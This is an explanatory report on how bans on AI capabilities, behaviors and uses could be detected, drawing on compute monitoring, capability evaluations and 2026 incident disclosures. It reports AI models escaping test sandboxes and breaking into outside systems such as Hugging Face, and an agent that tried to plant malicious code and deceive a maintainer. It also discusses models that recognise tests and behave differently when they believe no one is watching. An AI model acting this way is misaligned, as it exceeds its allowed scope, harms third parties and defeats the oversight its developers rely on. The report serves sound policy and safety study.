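# Detection before and after harm in bans on AI capabilities, behaviors and uses

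## Three kinds of AI ban and when each can be broken

A red line on artificial intelligence is a rule that an AI system must never be or do a certain thing, or that people must never use one in a certain way, whatever the benefit. A few red lines are already law, including the European Union's ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct or character. Many more are proposals from scientists, campaigners and international bodies, and they range from keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions to stopping AI systems from copying themselves. A red line is of little use unless someone can tell that a developer, user or system has crossed it, and how early anyone can tell depends largely on what the line forbids.

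A capability ban forbids building or possessing a system that can do a specified thing, even if it never does it. A behavior ban forbids an action by the AI system itself, whether or not a person asked for it. A use ban forbids people or states to use AI for a specified purpose.

Several lists of proposed red lines include breaking into computer networks. Suppose a company trains a model that can find a weakness in a hospital's network and get in. Under a capability ban, the company is in breach as soon as the model has that skill, even if nobody ever uses it. Under a behavior ban, the company may own the model, and the breach occurs when the model enters a network without permission, perhaps because a user asked it to recover a lost file and breaking in was the quickest way to do it. Under a use ban, owning the model is also legal, and a person violates the ban by directing the model to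 attack the hospital's network.

One intrusion can violate all three kinds of ban. When a model obeys an intruder, the intruder breaches the use ban and the model breaches the behavior ban at the same moment, because the behavior ban applies whether or not a human made a request. If a capability ban were also in force, it would have been breached earlier, possibly months earlier, on the developer's servers.

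### From training to harm

The stages, in order, are training, possession of the finished model, dangerous behavior or use, and harm, if any follows.

| Stage | In the break-in example | Ban breached here | Earliest point at which someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer runs the training that will produce the skill | None, unless a rule limits training itself | Before or during the run, from its size |
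| Possession | A model able to break in exists on the developer's servers | Capability ban | At the first test that looks for the skill |
| Behavior | The model enters a network that nobody told it to enter | Behavior ban | During the act, if someone is monitoring the model |
| Use | A person directs the model to enter the network | Use ban | At the instruction, if the provider monitors requests; often only after the intrusion |
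| Harm | Patient records leak, or hospital systems stop working | No new breach | When the damage shows |

An AI system can gain a banned skill partway through training, so a capability ban may be broken before the training run ends. Nobody sees the breach until someone carries out an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The breach dates from when the skill appeared, even if the test comes much later.

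ExploitGym, a test suite that academic researchers released in May 2026, is an evaluation of this sort. In each of its 898 tasks, the model has to turn a reported flaw in real software into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. If a capability ban on hacking had been in force, those scores would have been evidence of a breach of the ban that had already happened and, as far as the test went, had hurt no one. The evidence would not have been conclusive, because exploiting a known flaw is only one part of getting into a network, and a regulator would still have had to decide how many successes out of 898 make a model "able".

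Rules on training can act earlier still. A large training run is a precursor, meaning a step that must come before the harm and that governments can observe or ban separately. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged governments to start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. It came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Registration only lets governments know about a run. A cap on the size of runs could prevent a dangerous capability from developing, but it would also stop some runs that would have turned out harmless, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

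### Breach and harm

A breach is the moment when the prohibited thing exists or occurs. Harm may come later, at the same moment or never. The detection lag is the time from the breach until someone able to act on it recognizes it. The warning time is the time left between detection and harm, and whether it is long enough depends on how long a response takes. For some use bans, harm follows the breach almost immediately. Mass surveillance, for example, harms the people being watched for as long as it runs.

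Behavior bans are the least predictable in this respect, because a first occurrence can be trivial or serious. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, describes two cases from spring 2026. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorization and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. In early April, Sam Bowman, Anthropic's head of model safety, received an email from the company's Mythos model, then under test, saying it was on the internet. An email like that harms nobody and alerts someone well placed to act on the breach.

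The case that drew the most attention came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of two models, one of them an internal research model, in a closed environment with some safeguards turned off. The models got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The testers had asked the models to hack, but not to attack another company. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI called the actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test.

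OpenAI's chronology also shows that the date of a breach depends on how the ban is worded. In May the company's AI agents were using an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised that store and caused an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to leave the closed environment. A ban on unauthorized communication between agents would date the breach to May. A ban on breaking into computer systems would probably date it to early July, when the agents compromised the store inside OpenAI's own network. A ban limited to attacks on outsiders would date it to the intrusion into Hugging Face.

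Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the intrusion serious but its immediate consequences limited, and said similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Booth also reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face's public notice of July 16 described an automated attack by an unknown model, and OpenAI's disclosure followed on July 21. Hugging Face had therefore detected the intrusion but could not tell whether a criminal was directing the model, which would breach a use ban, or the model was acting unasked. The response depends on which it was, because arresting a person and shutting down a model are different tasks that fall to different people.

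### Where the distinction comes from

The Beijing participants listed five red lines without sorting them into kinds: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception are worded as capability bans, since no AI system "should be able to" do the thing in question. The line on power seeking is worded as a behavior ban, since no system "should take actions" to unduly increase its power and influence. The weapons line depends on how much a system adds to its users' abilities. The deception line concerns systems able to mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines. Such a system would undermine the tests that early detection relies on.

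*AI red lines*, published by the World Economic Forum in March 2025, explicitly separates unacceptable uses, which are constraints on people, from unacceptable behaviors, which are actions an AI system must not take even to serve a legitimate request, such as breaking into computer systems. It was written by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They expected governments to enforce use bans typically after a violation, through penalties, as with most rules on human conduct. For behavior bans they expected a mix of requirements before deployment, such as licensing or certification, and penalties after a violation. In both cases, a violation may occur before any harm does. The council members had no separate class for capabilities.

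*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a piece on the OECD's AI policy site, illustrates the difference between use bans and behavior bans with a pair of examples. A use ban on mass surveillance in public spaces forbids people to deploy a system for that purpose, even though the system may be capable of it. The matching behavior ban would require the system to be designed so that it never tracks the neighbors, even when its owner asks it to for security reasons. The argument for acting in advance is that fines, liability and even criminal penalties cannot deter a behavior that ends in irreversible loss of human control. That argument is strong for loss of control but much weaker for harms such as impersonation, where courts and victims can still respond after a first offense.

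The same two categories underlie the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It began on September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories, and now has over 300, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have the lines in operation and robustly enforced by then. The organizers also described more modest outcomes for the same date: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement by willing states to launch negotiations on a binding treaty.

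### The end-of-2026 goal

In early December 2026 governments have no such agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. What they signed in the autumn falls short of even the modest versions. In September a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Under that wording, a dangerous capability would lead to a meeting of states but would not be illegal.

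Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by September 22, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. That same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Two days later, in *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the organizers of the Global Call and the group AI Safety Connect welcomed the leaders' statement and asked governments to open negotiations on international thresholds, in effect acknowledging that negotiations had not yet begun.

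On November 9, nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It contains commitments on common evaluation methods, incident reporting, and mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. It prohibits nothing, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timetable runs well past the Global Call's date. EU ministers were still proposing a global agreement at the start of December, according to Хартия'97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Belarusian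 outlet's summary of Politico's reporting.

The autumn texts contain much of what a ban would need for detection, including tests, thresholds, incident reports and alerts about early signs of serious harm. Governments have agreed more readily on how to notice danger than on what to forbid.

### Proposals that mix the kinds

Sorting actual proposals into capability, behavior and use bans is harder than defining the terms. The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers any system able to carry out, on its own, attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The word "able" makes this a capability ban, which a developer can breach before any attack takes place. But while evaluators can watch a model enter a mock network, they have to infer the financial losses a real attack would cause. A regulator who waited for real losses would be enforcing a different rule, which a developer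 would breach much later.

The Global Call's organizers describe behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", which is an ability, and their cyber example combines all three kinds. It is listed under AI behaviors, but it prohibits the "uncontrolled release", an action by a company, of hacking agents with a certain capability, that of disrupting critical infrastructure. A laboratory that built such an agent and kept it in-house would apparently comply. If the agent then escaped on its own, as OpenAI's models did in July, lawyers could argue over whether the escape was a release.

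Self-replication allows a cleaner comparison because two of the lists treat it differently. The World Economic Forum's version says that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves, so the breach occurs with the first copy. The Global Call also lists self-replication under behaviors, but it prohibits developing systems "capable of replicating" without human authorization. A developer breaks this ban by building such a system, perhaps long before any copy exists, and only a test for the capability would reveal the breach.

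Officials also mix different kinds of ban. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines in September 2026. In a speech, he described a system that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers as "AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). This treats a behavior as proof of a capability. The inference is sound for an escape, but it comes late, because the model must have had the skill before it got out.

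## Checking a capability ban before harm

Regulators can check a capability ban by watching what goes into a model, especially computing power, or by testing the finished model and comparing its score with a threshold. Watching inputs can give them notice before a forbidden system exists, but computing power is not the same as ability, which they can test only once the system has been built.

### Watching chips, power and training runs

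Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. Outsiders can see chips and electricity more easily than algorithms or data, so proposals for early checks start with those. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035, and each needs to know that the other has stopped. As Gan explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

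Inspectors could check a training run before, during and after it takes place. Before the run, the developer would declare it, and under some proposals an authority would have to approve it. During the run, resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements would show whether the chips are doing the declared work. Afterwards, auditors could repeat parts of the training to check whether this produces the declared model. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found each of these measures in several of them.

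A breach could show up as an undeclared run, a run that exceeds a cap, chips missing from their registered site, a power draw that the declared work cannot explain, or a repeat of the training that yields a different model. Some owners would refuse entry. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest either presuming that refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear nonproliferation, or making refusal itself a violation.

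An undeclared training run breaches a rule on a precursor, but the capability ban itself may still be intact. A developer must obtain, install and power the chips before training starts, and a dangerous skill may take months of training to appear, so an inspector who discovers the run in its second week may be able to stop it before the model can do anything forbidden. An auditor who repeats the training afterwards is too late to prevent this because the model already exists.

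Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into checking declared computing and looking for undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors confirm that a model came from the training its developer described. For undeclared computing, they first account for the capacity of the known data centers. If a site's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and the developer has declared 70, the inspectors ask about the other 30. Then they have to rule out data centers that nobody has told them about.

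New AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site and, in the worst case, halt production.

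Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it matched only 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings. Epoch looked for large sites using public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies would do better. Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A million untraced chips would fill about a hundred sites of that size.

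### Why computation is only a proxy

A cap on computing power limits what AI can do only as long as a given level of capability takes a given amount of computing. Better training methods reduce that amount, so a smaller training run can produce the same model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a result. As the training run needed for a dangerous model shrinks, more buildings could house it, and a search that finds a large data center may miss a few racks in an ordinary building.

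Knowledge also spreads between developers. In Gan's model, the trailing country is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from methods that leak from the leader. An inspector who counted only that country's chips would badly misjudge how soon it could build a forbidden system. The 81% figure is illustrative, since it comes from fitting the model to a scenario and not from measurement.

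Some of a model's ability comes from computing power used after training, which a training cap doesn't count. In the spring of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got further without retraining when testers let it process more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, up to their limit of 100 million. A power meter also cannot show which skills a training run produces, and training that teaches a model to repair software may also teach it to break in.

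Even perfect monitoring would leave a policy question open. Inspectors might prove that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, but as Baker and colleagues point out, someone would still have to show that staying below that number prevents the danger.

Monitoring also gets more expensive as chips accumulate. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed training would reach the frozen frontier sooner the later it started. The trailing country would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause and less than six if it started two years in. The other country has to monitor more closely to deter it, and eventually the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement. In Gan's worked example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones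 it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the dates deserve little weight. The rise in monitoring costs is more believable, since it depends only on chips accumulating while the frontier stays fixed.

### Testing the finished model

Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes and specialist firms may also test them before or after release. A score can show a breach only if someone wrote down a threshold beforehand.

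OpenAI has such a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. A model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level because the model's preliminary test results were so strong.

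A law could ban models that testers have shown to have a capability, or it could ban models that testers cannot show to lack it. The second rule is much stricter, because testers can prove that a model has a capability far more easily than they can prove that it doesn't.

Neither rule catches a breach before it happens. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, the test requires the system that the ban forbids. Developers can shorten the detection lag by testing unfinished versions during training. If they test every two months and a skill appears at a random moment in between, the lag averages one month and never exceeds two, plus the time to run the test and read the results. This assumes that the first test after the skill appears will find it, which is often too optimistic.

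### How tests err

A test shows what the testers managed to get a model to do, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's April evaluation shows how much the result can depend on the number of attempts, which matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Taking over the evaluation's simulated network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, testers would have had a 70% chance of missing the skill with one attempt, 34% with three, and about 3% with ten.

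Further training can make a test result outdated. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. A regulator who had cleared Mythos Preview because it failed Cooling Tower would have been relying on an outdated result, even though the model's name had not changed.

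Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's tests, the model got through a hardened network in every run it completed. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and a setup error gave the model a head start in AISI's tests. Still, a regulator with only Irregular's findings might have placed GPT-6 Astra below a threshold that it probably meets. A model may also perform worse in a test than it would elsewhere, for example because it recognizes the test.

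A capability threshold can also ban too much, because it covers every system above it, including those that would never have hurt anyone. A ban on the skill of finding security flaws would deny a hospital's own security team a tool it needs, which is one drawback of banning too early. A high score may also overstate the danger. The Last Ones test had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Testing can itself do harm. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer.

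### The UK institute's cyber tests in 2026

After April, AISI built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and the testers had deliberately left a route through it. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find their own. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1.

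| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
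| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the result.

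The test conditions limit what can be concluded from these scores. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them in detail. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The testers also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials.

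Testing without safeguards is right for a capability ban, because the ban concerns what a system can do, and a thief or a careless developer could remove the safeguards. The setup error is a more serious weakness. The models began roughly where an intruder with a first foothold would, so the result is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in its next version. The runs also did not show whether a model could avoid detection by an alert security team. Even so, AISI regards the result as a floor on the models' abilities, and a median cost of $168 means that an attacker with the same access could afford many attempts.

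AISI is also struggling to keep its tests hard enough. It measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded that trend too. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length more than doubles in the time it takes to build a network like Zero Energy. That network was beaten the first time AISI used it, though AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last a lot longer. AISI again needs a harder test to measure the limits of what the strongest models can do.

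The finding supported OpenAI's own judgment that both Astra models had reached the Critical level. It led to several responses, but none was a ban. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for users who want broader access. Safeguards had already improved with GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The government advised potential victims in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organizations to expose less to the internet and patch flaws within hours.

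AISI's result did not stop the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published its system card on November 17 and launched the model at about the same time, and AISI's findings came out two weeks later. OpenAI knew of the danger before then because it had rated the model Critical itself, but everyone else had no independent result until the model was already on sale.

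### Who must test before release

The clearest legal duty is in Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. Companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones, must evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold determines which companies have to test, and the test results guide what they have to do next. This is a sensible use of an imprecise proxy, because if a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to evaluate it and complete some paperwork, but the model remains legal.

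The duty is vague about method. A Code of Practice under the act calls for companies to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code never defines these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. They also find this gap in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and in the voluntary commitments that 16 developers made at the Seoul AI summit.

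The missing detail matters because developers do much of the testing themselves. Rules in the EU, the United States and China require them to document and report on their own systems, and the United Nations (2025) warned that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. A company that tests its own model chooses the number of attempts, the token budget and the tools, and any of these can move a score across a threshold. If a high score made the model illegal, the company would have a strong reason to choose settings that keep the score low. The EU duty avoids some of this pressure because no score on its own makes a model illegal to hold.

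### What rival states can check

A government can order its own companies to admit inspectors, but it can't order a rival state to do so, and it will distrust whatever the rival chooses to show. Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes in advance. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because developers can copy models instantly and train them in secret. Both arguments are strong when applied to capabilities, but the second overstates the difficulty of verifying large training runs, which need many chips and a building that satellites can see.

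Some checks on computing need no new technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests using satellite imagery, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records to verify, without entering sensitive sites, that nobody has diverted chips. It also cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent for more intrusive inspection. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the treaty drafts that would cap training, the United States and China would each check compliance through their own intelligence efforts. They would also promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring, a provision borrowed from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

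Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, covering uses of thousands of chips over several months. One layer would use security features inside the chips to log what the chips do. Two more would use external devices. Taps would intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters would provide readings for inspectors to compare with the declared work. The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Each layer, fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still face the other five.

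With relatively little preparation, states could set up the layers that depend on people. It is unclear how well these would work, since whistleblower programs fail if everyone involved is loyal, and interviews fail if the people questioned lie well. The chip and device layers could be far more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

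One unsolved problem is how to confirm that chips supposedly used only to serve users are not secretly training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* expresses confidence in such a check only with at least one of three safeguards: proofs that account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or a recheck of outputs strict enough to cut the room for smuggled data below 0.01%. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes controlling the movement of information so that the two sides would not need chips they both trust.

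Secrecy is another obstacle, because no state wants to hand over its models to prove they are harmless. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends agreeing on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while model weights, training data and evaluation questions stay private. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that could let one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result is genuine without revealing the data. If the program is an evaluation, the proof shows that the score is genuine, but the score is still only a lower bound on the model's capability.

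Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It reports that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. The May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi began to open a channel for that contact by producing a plan for government talks on AI, though Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns to which the talks are vulnerable.

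Most of these methods give a state information about its rival's computing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the rival would have to show about the models themselves, namely that its known systems lack the dangerous capability, or at least the propensity to use it, and that it has no hidden systems. They consider both claims difficult to verify. Dangerous skills can emerge as a by-product of general progress, so a developer might have to remove them deliberately, and inspectors would then have to try to confirm that the skills were absent. Accepting a model that has the skill but refuses to use it does not solve the problem, because anyone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo the training behind those refusals. The rival would therefore also have to show that nobody had altered the model since the inspection.

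## Checking a behavior ban by tests and first occurrences

To check compliance with a behavior ban before anything goes wrong, a tester has to predict what a model will do, which is harder than measuring what it can do. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a network by telling it to try, but to find out whether it will break in without authorization, the tester has to build a situation that might lead it to do so and wait to see whether it does.

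How often a model misbehaves can depend heavily on the situation in which it is tested. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. A tester who tested only the ChatGPT setup might have passed a model that was dangerous inside OpenAI's own research systems.

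Testers also have to think of the situation that would bring out the behavior. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show how its Claude Mythos 5 model would act when a hacking test accidentally left it with internet access. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had never run an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one and thinks other gaps probably remain.

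### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Repeating the test does not reveal the difference, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass every time.

The latest findings don't settle how much of the recent improvement in models' behavior is real. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. But the two organizations disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models should be safer in ordinary use too if training is the cause. But they may only have become better at spotting tests, in which case a regulator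 could not count their better scores as compliance.

Anthropic's test results are hard to use as a guide to how its models would behave on real systems. When Anthropic re-created a situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might have stopped on a real network, in which case 30% is too high. But Mythos 5 had also kept stating that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, so such statements are weak evidence that a model would hold back on a real network. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

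Because tests are uncertain in this way, evaluators rely partly on what happens after release. In March 2026, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. The discovery doesn't contradict METR's review, which relied on the model's record in public use, but it does show that a lack of known incidents may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

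### How many runs a rare behavior takes

Even a model that never recognizes a test can pass by luck if the behavior is rare. If the behavior occurs with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that it never appears in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 5%, which takes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

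Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 provide rates for the formula. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test. In 10 of them, AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations in 6 of them.

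| Runs counted | Share with the behavior | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | About 35 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | About 13 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | About 103 |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | About 70,000 |
| Anthropic's later re-creation, Mythos 5 only | About 80% | 2 |

Neither 10 in 122 nor 6 in 141,006 is a general rate of misbehavior. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but these runs affected each other or shared a setup. At AISI, one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and reused, so a breach in one run made breaches in others more likely. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same exercise, and all four hit the same company. The runs were also far from typical of deployment, because both organizations were testing hacking skill with the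 usual safeguards off and the agents could reach the internet.

The rate also depends on which runs are counted in the total. In August Anthropic found a seventh run among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

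The last row of the table is the most useful for a regulator. Two runs in the right situation reveal as much about Mythos 5 as tens of thousands of runs spread over a mixture of exercises. Testers therefore gain more from inventing new situations than from repeating old ones. But Anthropic knew which situation to build only because the model had already misbehaved in it.

By the same arithmetic, if testers see no breach in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% level. A thousand clean runs are compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 breaches in a million runs after release.

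### Detection lags in three disclosures

When testing misses a behavior, the first occurrence is the next chance to detect it. Disclosures by AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI in July and August 2026 include unusually exact dates that show how long detection took.

AISI's agents misbehaved between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines, so nearly all of the three-day delay came before the alert. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on human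 vigilance.

Of the 19 unauthorized actions that AISI counted, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI can't say for certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

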